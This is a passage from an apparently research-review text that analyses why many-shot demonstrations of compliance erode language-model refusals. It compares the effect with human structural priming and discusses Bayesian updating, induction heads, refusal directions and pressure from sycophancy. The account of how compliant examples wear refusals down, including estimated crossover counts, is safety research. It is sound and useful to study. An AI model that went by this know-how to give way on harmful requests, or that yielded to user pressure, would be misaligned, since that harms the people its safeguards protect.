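| 100 | 5 | 99.3% | 0 | 50% |

At 25 examples, the model with the weaker prior complies half the time, while the other still refuses more than 99% of requests. The second model's log-odds of complying have risen by the same amount as the first's, from −10 to −5, but a test that stopped at 25 examples would make it look immune.

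Doubling the distance to the crossover quadruples the number of examples needed because each example adds less evidence than the one before. The first adds 1 to the log-odds and the twenty-fifth only 0.1. In the toy error rule of the previous section, the same change in the starting point raised the crossover from 12 examples to 22. This contrast depends on a. If a were 0, every example would count fully, and the crossover in the evidence formula would rise from 5 examples to 10.

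The numbers here are illustrative. Real values of b, g and a must be measured, and they can trade off against one another. As under the error rule, a model that keeps refusing might have a very low starting point (b) or respond very little to each example (g close to zero). If b is very low, the refusals would still erode with enough examples. If g is zero, the model does not treat the demonstrations as evidence about itself, so adding more would have no effect. Compliance rates near zero can't distinguish these two cases, but changes in the log-odds could.

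### Counting and the error rule

Zhou and colleagues took the inverse frequency effect as a sign of error-driven learning. A learner that merely counts shows the effect too. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, use the standard example of a coin with an unknown bias. After k heads in a number of tosses, an ideal observer who began with no preference predicts heads with probability

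(k + 1) / (tosses + 2)

This estimate is the proportion of heads after adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the observed tosses. One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give 0.5, but the second estimate has more weight, so another head raises it only to 0.51, compared with 0.6 for the first.

To compare counting with the error rule, let p be the current estimate and n its weight, the number of past observations it is worth, including imaginary ones. If the outcome occurs again, the new estimate is

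new p = (np + 1) / (n + 1) = p + (1 − p) / (n + 1)

Since 1 − p is the error, counting is an error rule with a learning rate of 1/(n + 1). When n = 9, one example has the same effect as in the first toy rule with r = 0.1, so we could not distinguish the two learners by varying only how surprising a single example is.

After the first example, the counter's learning rate falls from 1/10 to 1/11, then to 1/12 and so on, while the fixed rate stays at 1/10. If p starts at 0.02, it passes one half at the seventh example with the fixed rate and at the ninth with counting.

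The bigger difference is that order affects only the learner with the fixed rate. Suppose both learners start at 0.5, and the context contains five compliant answers and five refusals. The counter ends at 0.5 in any order, because only the totals matter. The learner with the fixed rate of 0.1 ends at 0.42 if the refusals come last and at 0.58 if the compliant answers come last, because each new example reduces the influence of all the earlier ones.

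An experiment on order is therefore more informative than one on surprise, although even a recency effect would not rule out Bayesian inference. Simple counting assumes that the source of the examples never changes, but a Bayesian learner that allows for change would give more weight to recent evidence. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a language model that read 1,000 numbers with an average of 300 and then more numbers with an average of 700. The model's predictions quickly settled around the new average, while their spread took longer to adjust. With simple counting, the predicted average would have taken another 1,000 numbers to get halfway, to 500.

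A late refusal could provide another test. At 90% compliance, one refusal cancels about nine further compliant answers under both counting and the error rule. But Bigelow and colleagues' model compares two hypotheses instead of estimating a rate, and it treats matching and non-matching answers as equal and opposite evidence, so one compliant answer would cancel one refusal. With the rates assumed earlier, 80% for the complying type and 1% for the refusing type, a refusal subtracts only 1.6 from the log-odds that the assistant is the complying type, while a compliant answer adds 4.4, because the refusing type complies far less often than the complying type refuses.

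### Tests of Bayesian consistency

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that every Bayesian learner must have if the order of its data carries no information. If a model sees 50 coin flips and then generates more itself, its probability of heads for flip 80 should, on average, equal its probability for flip 51. The flips it generates contain no new information about the coin, so they shouldn't shift its prediction in any consistent direction.

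Falck and colleagues tested models from Llama 2 to GPT-4. In the coin-flip tests, most models passed when they generated 25 flips but often failed at 100. Nearly all failed a similar test with normally distributed numbers. In some models, uncertainty also shrank too slowly as the evidence grew. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

This test bears directly on live conversations, where the model writes the earlier answers itself. If a Bayesian model received a series of comparable harmful requests and drew its answers from its own probabilities, those answers would not wear down its refusals on average. An early compliant answer would make later compliance more likely in some conversations, an early refusal would make it less likely in others, and the two effects would balance. Any steady rise in compliance would have to come from the requests or from a departure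 from Bayesian updating. The failures on long sequences suggest that such departures are possible, though those failures occurred with coin flips and numbers in old models.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesian learners but argue that this makes their predictions only slightly worse. After 256 binary observations, Qwen2.5-7B did worse than an exact Bayesian by 0.020 bits per prediction and the 14B version by 0.011, where the outcome of a fair coin flip carries 1 bit. With few observations, the models' predictions were also much closer to the Bayesian answer than to the observed proportion, which would give zero probability to any outcome that had not happened yet.

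They also traced the sensitivity to order to the information transformers receive about each word's position. Small networks trained without this information gave the same predictions for every order of the data, and each of four standard ways of supplying it made the predictions vary. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, likewise found that models broadly update as they should and that most of their mistakes come from poor priors.

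This is a good reply for someone who wants to use Bayes' rule as an approximation, but departures from the rule can still matter when the average loss is small. A shift of 0.5 in the log-odds hardly changes the probability of compliance when the log-odds are −5, but it adds 12 percentage points at the crossover, where they are 0. Order effects that barely change a measure of overall prediction could therefore decide whether a model refuses when it is already close to complying.

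### Asymmetric updating

In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) found that Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, apparently gave wins more weight than losses when choosing between slot machines. A learner that is only estimating how often a machine pays out should weight them equally. In each of 50 simulations, the model made 96 choices between pairs of machines, with all earlier results in its context. The researchers then fitted a rule that updates estimates from prediction errors, and found a learning rate of 0.87 for results that were better than expected and 0.10 for results that were worse. People show a similar but weaker bias in the same task.

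When the context also gave results for machines the model had not chosen, the bias reversed for those machines. It disappeared when the context said that someone else had made the choices. Simple counting predicts none of this, because a win is the same evidence about a machine whoever played it.

The best reply comes from Schubert and colleagues, who trained small transformers from scratch to earn as much as possible in these tasks, a procedure known to produce nearly optimal Bayesian learners. These networks had the same biases, so unequal learning rates may be part of a sensible strategy in a task that rewards good choices, rather than a failure of inference. The learning rates also only describe behaviour, which some other process could have produced.

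The slot machine results are only loosely relevant to refusals, since demonstrations contain no rewards. The effect of who made the choice is more relevant, because if demonstrations are evidence about the assistant, it should matter whether the context attributes the answers to the assistant or to someone else.

### Uneven paths and unequal weights

The smooth curves in the persona experiments come from lists of similar examples, and other kinds of text produce more irregular changes. In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and, after every sentence, rated how happy, sad or frightening the story was. The ratings rose and fell with the plot, so no single curve could describe them. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave language models data about an unknown function one point at a time. The models' confidence fell and then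 recovered, even though each point should have narrowed the possibilities. The order of the points affected when the fall occurred.

The story results are the easier of the two to reconcile with Bayesian inference. A sentence in which the hero falls into a hole is evidence for a sad story and a rescue is evidence for a happy one, so an ideal reader's judgement would fluctuate too. The researchers still defend a Bayesian interpretation, but they acknowledge that the amount of evidence varies so much between texts that it is difficult to model directly. This limits the formula's use for live conversations, where requests and answers vary far more than in a list of demonstrations. Lei and Cooper's result is harder to reconcile with Bayesian inference, because they compared the models with a standard statistical method and attribute the larger swings to the models and not to the data alone.

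Li and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that language models may not weigh evidence accurately. They gave nine open models, from 8 to 397 billion parameters, the same 64 coin flips either as a full list or as a summary of the totals. An ideal observer would count either version as 64 observations. The researchers then added new flips and used the change in each model's estimates to measure how much weight it gave the original ones. The flips counted for between 20 and 53 observations when listed and between 9 and 151 when summarized. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

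Li and colleagues infer that the models re-read the context at each prediction instead of keeping a running count of the evidence, and that the weight of the evidence depends on its form and on the question. When three of the models reasoned in writing before they answered, they wrote down the counts, and the 64 flips were worth 58 to 67 observations whether they were listed or summarized. Two recent commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, also gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 55 to 73% of the weight it gave the list.

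The same experiments only partly support the idea that steering changes the prior. Steering at every position in the text shifted the log-odds by a constant amount, as Bigelow and colleagues' formula requires. When the researchers steered only once, at the end of the old evidence, sixteen new flips removed most of the effect in two 8B models, but not in a third, larger model.

Given these results, the formula still summarizes average behaviour in long lists of similar examples, which is how researchers usually test erosion. But the results make it unlikely that g is a fixed property of a model, because the same evidence can count for more or less depending on how the context presents it. They also mean that a compliance rate doesn't fully measure a model's state. Two contexts could produce the same compliance rate, but adding one more refusal to each could restore most of the model's refusals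 in the first and barely change its behaviour in the second.

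## The view that context leaves activation and patterns to copy

The third view is that recent material is easier to reuse simply because speakers and language models have to keep it available. A speaker needs recent words to follow a conversation, and a language model needs earlier text to write a sensible continuation. If this view is right, priming is a by-product of ordinary memory, and the erosion of refusals might be a by-product of a model's general ability to copy. Neither would require correcting a prediction, as error-driven learning does, or judging what kind of text this is, as Bayesian inference does.

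### Residual activation

Pickering and Branigan (1998), in *The Representation of Verbs*, explained priming with a network that has a node for each verb and a node for each structure. "Give" and "send" both have links to the double-object node and the prepositional node. Saying "The man gives the dog a bone" activates the node for "give", the double-object node and the link between them. Until this activation fades, the speaker is more likely to use the double-object form again. If the next sentence uses "send", only the structure node's activation contributes to this effect, but if it uses "give" again, the activated link strengthens it. The same mechanism therefore explains both ordinary priming and the lexical boost, which is the stronger priming that occurs when the verb is repeated.

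To test this, they asked 36 people to complete written fragments. "The racing driver showed the torn overall" invites a prepositional ending, because an overall can't be the recipient, while "The racing driver showed the helpful mechanic" invites a double object. The next relevant fragment, such as "The patient showed", allowed either. People repeated the earlier structure 17.2 percentage points more often than they used the alternative when the two fragments shared a verb, and 4.4 points more often when the verbs differed.

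The smaller effect was not statistically reliable across participants, so a second experiment used two primes before each target, all with different verbs. The effect rose to about 19 points. Counting only the two structures of interest, the effects in log-odds were about 1.0 with a shared verb, 0.3 after one prime with a different verb and 1.1 after two. Two effects of 0.3 don't add up to 1.1, but the single-prime estimate was imprecise. The meta-analysis by Mahowald and colleagues found an average of 0.51 for primes without shared words, and twice that is close to 1.1.

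Three further experiments used the same verb in prime and target but changed its tense, aspect or number. This did not weaken priming, which suggests that the links belong to the verb itself rather than to a particular form such as "gave".

### The two-mechanism account

Priming can survive ten intervening sentences, which short-lived activation does not easily explain. Hartsuiker and colleagues therefore proposed two mechanisms in 2008. In their account, brief activation tied to particular words produces the lexical boost, while slow learning produces the priming that remains when the words change. Chang, Dell and Bock had earlier proposed much the same division.

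Tooley (2020), in *Contrasting mechanistic accounts of the lexical boost*, notes that researchers who attribute priming to two mechanisms largely agree about the slow one but not about the brief one, which produces the lexical boost. The boost could come from residual activation, conscious memory of the wording, or a form of error-driven learning that fades quickly. Tooley tracked the eye movements of 54 students as they read pairs of sentences with the same verb in the same unusual structure, such as "The speaker selected by the group gave a presentation". Some of the first sentences had extra words at the end, which came too late to change how surprising the structure was. These words should therefore make no difference if the boost comes from error-driven learning. But students read the second sentence more easily after the shorter version, as they should if activation fades with time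 or further reading.

In a second experiment, a prime that shared many words with the target but had a different structure produced no boost, so memory of the wording alone was not enough. Both experiments measured reading rather than choices between structures, but they suggest that the boost comes from a short-lived mechanism other than error-driven learning or word-for-word memory. On the two-mechanism account, residual activation explains only part of priming.

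### A memory model of priming

Reitter, Keller and Moore (2011), in *A Computational Cognitive Model of Syntactic Priming*, built both mechanisms into ACT-R, a general model of human memory and thought that psychologists also apply to many other tasks. Each sentence structure is an item in memory with a level of activation:

activation = log (t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d)) + activation from linked words + random noise

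Each t is the number of seconds since one past exposure to the structure, and d is the decay rate, usually 0.5. When two structures can express the same meaning, the model uses the one with the higher activation.

If only the first term is counted and d = 0.5, a single exposure 10 seconds ago contributes 10^(−0.5), or 0.316, and the activation is the logarithm of that, −1.15. Exposures 10, 20 and 40 seconds ago contribute 0.316, 0.224 and 0.158, which sum to 0.698 and give an activation of −0.36. The two older exposures therefore raise the activation by 0.79.

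After a single exposure, activation falls by 1.15 with every tenfold increase in the delay, so it falls as much between 1 and 10 seconds as between 100 and 1,000. The same formula therefore produces both a rapid early loss and an effect that lasts many minutes.

The logarithm also produces an inverse frequency effect. Suppose that past exposures sum to 0.1 for a rare structure and to 1 for a common one. Another exposure, now 10 seconds old, adds 0.316 to each sum. The rare structure's activation rises by log(0.416/0.1), or 1.43, and the common one's by log(1.316/1), or 0.27. This calculation involves no prediction or prediction error, so the inverse frequency effect does not rule out every memory account.

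But this version of the effect depends on how often the structure has occurred, not on how well it suits the verb. The formula's first term therefore can't explain the shift that Fazekas and colleagues found after surprising sentences, because their participants had heard both structures equally often.

Reitter and colleagues call the first term "learning" because it keeps a lasting record of use. The second term is their brief mechanism, in which words in the current sentence pass activation to structures they have recently appeared with. A prepositional sentence with "give" strengthens the link from "give" to that structure, so using "give" again favours the same structure, which produces the lexical boost.

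The model does better on ordinary priming than on the boost. In one simulation, it produced the prepositional form 38% of the time after a prepositional prime and 23% after a double-object prime, even with a delay of 1 to 17 minutes. In another, with up to 25 primes, each additional prepositional prime raised the log-odds of that form by 0.024, but the more common double-object form showed no reliable increase.

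The lexical boost simulation had 20,000 trials per condition. When prime and target shared no content words, the model used the double-object form 89.7% of the time after a double-object prime and 83.8% after a prepositional one. The odds ratio was 1.68, almost exactly the average of 1.67 in experiments on people. When the two sentences shared a verb, the figures were 99.98% and 9.8%, an odds ratio of about 46,000, compared with an average of 3.26 in people. The links therefore change priming in the right direction but by far too much, and Reitter and colleagues acknowledge that the correct rule for learning them is unclear.

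One prediction about the links did hold up. If all words pass on activation, repeating any word should strengthen short-term priming, not just repeating the verb or main noun. In a large collection of telephone conversations, repetition of structure faded faster when the phrases shared more words, as expected if shared words briefly boost priming. Repeating the main word had no detectable extra effect.

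The memory model also explains priming from a speaker's own sentences more easily than error-driven learning does. Reitter and colleagues object that Chang, Dell and Bock's network produces an error only when it receives a sentence from outside. In the memory model, using a structure strengthens it regardless of who chose it. This difference matters for live conversations, where a language model writes the earlier answers itself.

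### Copying heads in a transformer

The nearest equivalent in a language model is the induction head, a type of attention head. A transformer has many attention heads (Llama 2 7B has 1,024), and each selects earlier text in its own way. An induction head selects text that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word and makes that text more likely to come next.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, use the example of the word "waxwing", which a model might process as three tokens, or pieces of text: "w", "ax" and "wing". If the word has already occurred and the model reaches "w" again, copying takes three steps:

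1. An earlier layer has already added to the representation of each token some information about the token before it. The representation of "ax" therefore includes the fact that it followed "w".
2. An induction head in a later layer compares the current "w" with this information and gives most of its attention to "ax".
3. The head raises the probability that "ax" comes next.

This works even for random strings of tokens, which have no meaning or grammar. The three steps describe this behaviour without reference to inference, though a supporter of the evidence view could say that the model has inferred that the text repeats itself.

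Elhage and colleagues identified induction heads in 2021, and early work suggested that they were responsible for most in-context learning. The ability to copy is less concentrated than this work implied. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed heads one after another, starting with the weakest copiers. Copying declined almost steadily from the first removal, so nearly every head seems to contribute something.

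### Copying false demonstrations

Copying exact text can't explain much of the erosion of refusals, because compliant answers to different requests have few words in common. It may explain why some of Dai and Patel's models adopted the format of the demonstrations while still refusing. To wear down refusals, copying would have to work between requests that are similar but not identical.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found heads that do this in earlier models. They gave models up to 40 demonstrations of a classification task, such as judging whether a sentence about finance was positive. In some prompts, every label was wrong in a consistent way. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was 28 percentage points less accurate after 40 of these false demonstrations than after 40 correct ones. When only half the labels were wrong, the gap was 12 points. On tasks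 with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the same wrong label that the demonstrations had used, so it was copying them and not just making more errors.

The researchers then read out the prediction the model would have made if it had stopped at each layer. Up to about layer 13 of GPT-J, correct and false demonstrations led to similar accuracy. After that, accuracy fell when the demonstrations were false. On all but one dataset, stopping at layer 16 gave better answers than running the whole model.

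The researchers found heads in the later layers that attend to the labels of similar earlier examples. In a toy task, the demonstrations falsely labelled "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport". When the model reached "beet", one of these heads attended to those three labels and made "sport" more likely. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap on average across 14 datasets and barely affected accuracy after correct demonstrations. Removing five random heads made little difference. They had chosen the five heads using only the toy task, so the same heads evidently copy labels in many tasks.

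This is the best direct evidence that copying can override an answer the model would otherwise have given. However, most of the gap remained, and the pattern was much clearer in GPT-J than in other models. Switching off all the late attention heads raised GPT-J's accuracy after false demonstrations from 37% to 48%. Accuracy rose from 42% to 46% in GPT-2 XL and did not rise at all in GPT-NeoX. The test also measured wrong labels, not refusals. A label is usually a word the model can copy from the context, whereas complying with a request requires writing a new answer.

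*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a later study of demonstrations in which every sum is off by one, identified two more groups of heads that help process false demonstrations. It also warns against simply removing the heads that copy falsehoods, because they contribute to useful abilities such as solving ciphers and adding in base 8. Safety training that suppressed copying in general could likewise weaken useful abilities.

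### Copying meanings and tasks

Feucht and colleagues found a second kind of induction head, which copies the meaning of a whole word rather than individual tokens. When they disabled these meaning heads in Llama 2 7B, the model got worse at translating lists of words and giving synonyms, but could still copy exactly. When they disabled the token heads instead, it could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense, and when asked to copy a sentence, it wrote a paraphrase. Llama 3 8B, with its token heads disabled, replaced a loop in some code with a shorter expression that did the same thing. The results were similar in a third model and less clear in a fourth.

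Copying by meaning heads is closer to what the erosion of refusals would require, but it is a poor match for structural priming, which preserves a sentence's form while its meaning changes. A compliant answer to a new request may repeat only the behaviour of answering, without the wording or meaning of the earlier answers.

Function vector heads, discussed in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025), are a better candidate. These heads represent the task the demonstrations share, such as giving a word's opposite. Researchers extract function vectors from the heads' activity and use them as steering vectors to make the model perform the task without demonstrations.

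Yin and Steinhardt compared function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads of either kind and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, each with ten demonstrations. Some heads do both jobs, so in the main comparison, when they disabled one kind, they left the strongest heads of the other kind in place. In that comparison, for models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling function vector heads lowered it greatly. The difference was greater in larger models.

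These results are evidence that demonstrations don't work mainly by copying, at least in the simple sense of repeating what followed the same text earlier. But the two mechanisms seem related. Many function vector heads behaved like induction heads early in training and changed later, and none changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that copying helps a model learn the more abstract mechanism.

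Function vector heads also make the third view harder to distinguish from the second, the evidence view. A head that represents "the task here is to give opposites" has in effect identified what kind of text the context is, as the evidence view requires. The third view would then explain how the model does what the second view describes. The two conflict only if the third view includes the stronger claim that recent material has its effect through availability alone, regardless of what it indicates about the assistant.

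### Fading without elapsed time

The comparison with human memory fails on one basic point, because a transformer's context does not decay with time. In people, activation fades and the exact wording of a sentence is soon lost. A transformer keeps a representation of every earlier token in its context and can attend to any of them each time it produces a new one, even if the user waits an hour between messages.

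An old demonstration can still lose influence in two ways. One is position, because models receive information about where each token stands, and a head can use it to favour nearby text. The other is competition. The attention weights of a head add up to 1, so more text means more competitors for the same total. In standard attention, each token receives a score s for how well it matches what the head is looking for, and its weight is

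e^s / (the sum of e^s over all available tokens)

Suppose one token in a demonstration has a high score and every other token has a score of 0. The table gives the weight on that token as unrelated text accumulates.

| Other tokens | Weight if the score is 5 | Weight if the score is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% |

Among 10,000 other tokens, the stronger match still receives most of the attention, while the weaker one receives almost none. A demonstration therefore loses influence more slowly the better it matches the current request, and an old one can regain its influence when a similar request arrives.

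In Reitter and colleagues' model, unrelated sentences affect a structure's activation only through the time they take, so a minute of unrelated talk weakens it as much as a minute of silence. Silence has no effect on a transformer, but unrelated text can have a large one. So a decay rate measured in seconds in people has no direct counterpart in a language model, even if effects weaken with distance in both.

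### Predictions for refusals

Copying is a third possible explanation for the rise in compliance that Dai and Patel found. Heads like those Halawi and colleagues found attend to examples that resemble the current one, and harmful requests resemble each other. The compliant answers would influence the model because they follow similar requests, not because they are surprising.

An attention head that weights every matching answer equally behaves much like the evidence view's simple counter, because only the totals matter. A strong recency effect would therefore require heads that also give more weight to nearby text. The initial tendency to refuse would have to come from other parts of the network, since a head that only copies has no prior.

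The most distinctive prediction of the copying account is that disabling the attention heads that do the copying, while leaving the demonstrations in place, should restore most refusals. Disabling five heads in GPT-J similarly restored some of its correct answers. If refusals stayed low, something other than copying would be causing the erosion.

In a live conversation, copying alone should reinforce whichever behaviour comes first. Some conversations would then move towards consistent refusal and others towards consistent compliance.

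## The view that refusals are too unlike sentence choices

The error-driven, evidence and copying views all assume that context can shift a refusal much as it shifts the choice of sentence form. A sceptic can reject that assumption because refusing and complying differ in meaning, developers train refusals using preferences and rewards, refusals can shift much further than sentence forms, and live conversations involve social pressures that priming experiments leave out. If these differences matter enough, measurements of one effect would be no basis for predicting the other, even if the two followed similar curves.

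### Form and content

"Gave the child the ball" and "gave the ball to the child" describe the same event, so a speaker loses nothing by reusing the form of the last sentence. Refusing and complying give the user different things, and the choice between them may determine whether someone gets hurt. A speaker with a strong reason to prefer one form would probably resist a small push towards the other, and a model trained to refuse has something like such a reason.

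There is good evidence that refusals depend on what an answer would provide. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) collected requests that models sometimes refused, all for usable material such as instructions or code. None came from the most harmful category. Jordan then replaced 265 of them with requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the replacements on all four attempts. If the change had made no difference, they would have answered only about 29 on all four.

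Refusals involve some choices of form, such as whether to apologise. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4% by early 2026. A sceptic could say that these choices are the proper counterpart of sentence structure, so priming research might predict when a model apologises but not when it refuses. Some of Dai and Patel's models did copy the format of the demonstrations while still refusing.

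However, psycholinguists use forms with the same meaning to isolate the effect of structure, and none of the three proposed mechanisms requires the meanings to match. The update rules for error and evidence depend only on an outcome's probability, not its meaning. In the persona experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, the answers had opposite meanings, and context still shifted the choice between them along a smooth curve. Refusing and complying differ in meaning, which is a good reason to expect a stronger initial preference that varies with the request, but not a reason to expect context to have no effect.

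### Refusal inside the model

Researchers have also looked for refusal in models' internal activity. At each layer, a language model represents text as long lists of numbers. A direction is a pattern in those numbers that can be strong or weak. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one such direction behind refusal in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. This fit the comparison with priming because a single quantity seemed to determine whether a model refused, much as one number can describe a speaker's preference for a sentence form.

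Later work has revised the finding. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes ranges of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions in every model tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of requests with missing information and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The categories had different directions, with a typical similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But strengthening any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused both harmless and harmful requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for more information. A single quantity is therefore still a fair summary of whether a model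 refuses, though not of how it refuses.

Models also represent the harmfulness of a request separately from their tendency to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that strengthening the harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of whether the instructions are harmful. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similarity of only 0.16 between the two signals in GPT-OSS.

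Refusal depends on other parts of the model too. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) studied two small models and found a separate representation, in the later layers, of how compliant a character the model was playing. Whether the model expressed a refusal depended on this representation. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that when models reason in writing before they answer, their refusals depend partly on that reasoning.

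Choosing between two sentence forms that describe giving has no obvious counterpart to a judgement of harm, which supports the sceptic. But the separation between judging harm and refusing also allows for an effect like priming, because context could change whether a model refuses without changing its judgement that the request is harmful. Zhong and Li's result fits the evidence view especially well, since compliant answers in the context are evidence of a compliant character. This connection is a guess, though, because their experiments did not include demonstrations.

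### Preferences from exposure and from reward

People's preferences between sentence forms come largely from how often they have heard or read each one. A language model's refusals come from training with preference data and rewards. This training can make compliance with harmful requests rare even if it was common in the original training text. A sceptic can therefore argue that a change in frequencies should shift people's sentence preferences but need not shift a model's refusals.

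This argument is weaker than it sounds, because training on examples and training with rewards both adjust a model's weights to make some continuations more probable. A low probability of compliance looks the same whether it came from rare examples or low rewards. Training with rewards could still teach a model to discount certain kinds of context, which would reduce the effect of each demonstration as well as the initial probability of compliance. But using rewards doesn't guarantee this, so particular models would have to be tested for it.

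A related doubt is whether models pick up patterns from their context as people do from what they hear. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, text versions of three artificial-language experiments and compared the results with those of the people in the original studies.

One experiment tested people and models on a language that combined marker words with content words according to fixed rules. After 24 example sentences, they judged 96 more in four rounds, without feedback. Half of the 96 were ungrammatical. People made fewer errors in later rounds, especially when the marker words were very frequent. The models' error rates stayed roughly constant, and more frequent markers did not help them. o3-mini rejected nearly every sentence, including the correct ones. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the correct ones and made slightly fewer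 errors overall than people did, so it could do the task even though it did not improve.

In another experiment, participants judged strings of letters and learned after each judgement whether they were right. Both models improved over 120 strings, as people had over 480. Like people, both also did better on the simpler grammar.

In the remaining experiment, participants saw nine invented nouns, some with a regular plural ending and the rest with irregular ones, and then formed plurals of new nouns. The table shows how often they used the regular ending.

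| | Five of nine nouns regular | Three of nine nouns regular |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 65% | 52% |
| o3-mini | 76% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 5% |

The models' failure to improve is only weak evidence against the comparison with priming. Half the test sentences were wrong and the models got no feedback, so they had little to learn from. Judging whether a sentence is grammatical is also harder than reusing a familiar form, which is all that priming involves. And each version of the language was tested with only five human participants and five runs per model. The frequency of the markers made no difference to the models' results, which is harder to reconcile with the comparison because frequency drives learning from exposure in people.

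Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, found closer parallels between people and neural networks. They studied networks that can learn both from context and by changing their weights, which they call in-weight learning. People learn categories that follow a simple rule better when the examples are grouped by category, but learn better from mixed examples when there is no simple rule. A small transformer showed both patterns. When there was a simple rule, it could learn from context, and grouping helped. When there wasn't, it made errors in context that then changed its weights, and grouping hurt because training on the second category overwrote what it had learned about the first.

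The researchers had prepared this network with blocked examples, which explains why it did better with blocked examples in context. But GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which had no such preparation, also did better with blocked examples on a task where an animal's colour and species determined its position on a grid. In the human version of that task, 47 of 58 people worked out the positions of new animals after blocked examples, compared with 36 of 60 after mixed ones.

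The small network also showed a trade-off between quick learning and lasting memory. When the researchers hid some of the examples in its context, it learned more slowly and made more errors. The errors caused larger weight changes, so it retained more once the context was gone. People whose working memory is under heavier load show a similar trade-off.

These results are good evidence against the general objection that people and models learn from examples in unrelated ways, although the tasks involved neither priming nor refusals. They also raise a problem for comparing cumulative priming with the erosion of refusals. Russin and colleagues liken in-context learning to human working memory and in-weight learning to slow, incremental learning. Erosion happens entirely in context, whereas Chang, Dell and Bock attribute lasting priming to small weight changes. By that division, the closest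 human counterpart to erosion would be working out a rule from a few examples, and cumulative priming would correspond to the model's training.

### The size of the shift

On average, a structural prime raises the use of a sentence form from about 50% to 63%, compared with a prime of the opposite kind. In the persona experiments, 128 examples could take a model from almost never giving the persona's answer to almost always giving it, which looks more like a reversal than a larger priming effect.

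Much of the contrast between refusals and sentence choices comes from comparing one prime with many examples. One prime shifts a speaker's log-odds by about 0.26, half the difference between opposite primes, while moving from 1% to 99% takes a shift of 9.2. If every example added 0.26, 36 examples would be enough. If each example added less than the one before, as in the evidence formula with a = 0.5, it would take about 1,300.

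A model could therefore go completely from refusing to complying in steps no larger than those in people, provided that the effects of successive exchanges don't shrink too quickly. The sceptic would have a stronger case if a single exchange moved models much further than a single prime moves people.

### Pressure, agreement and consistency

Besides any examples it contains, a live conversation may include a user who insists or flatters, and a model may tend to agree with the user or stay consistent with its own earlier answers. These influences are not structural priming, but they could all affect whether the model refuses.

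Jordan tested the effect of one earlier exchange on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The 60 test questions asked for a critical opinion about a type of institution, which the models often declined to give. Each model received each question ten times on its own and ten times after each kind of earlier exchange. Starting with a harmless factual question lowered the compliance rate in all nine models, by 17.8 percentage points on average. The rate should have risen if answering one question simply made a model more likely to answer the next.

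The effect of an earlier refusal depended on the model. Anthropic's Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the questions when it received them alone and 65.8% after it had refused a more extreme version of the same request. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. This sequence of requests also affects people, but the average effect is small, with an odds ratio of 1.46 in one meta-analysis. The shifts in the two models were about 1.5 and −2.9 in log-odds, many times larger than the effect of one structural prime on a person, which also supports the sceptic's argument about size.

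The experiment has only limited relevance to harmful requests. In most of the refusals, the model said it had no basis for an opinion, and a factual question at the start may have made an opinion seem even less appropriate. When Jordan used requests from public benchmarks instead, no model complied significantly more often after refusing a larger request. Still, the results show that one earlier turn can have effects that a count of compliant answers would not predict.

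A model's tendency to agree with the user seems to affect its refusals mainly when the user applies pressure. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) trained three Qwen3.5 models on sycophantic answers, which flatter users or endorse their views too readily. This substantially weakened the models' refusals when the user urged them to comply. They also tried a training method that limits how much sycophancy a model acquires. In the largest model, this method reduced sycophancy by 62% relative to ordinary training but increased refusals of plain harmful requests by only 2.1%. Under pressure, however, a selected version of that model recovered about 95% of the refusals lost in ordinary training.

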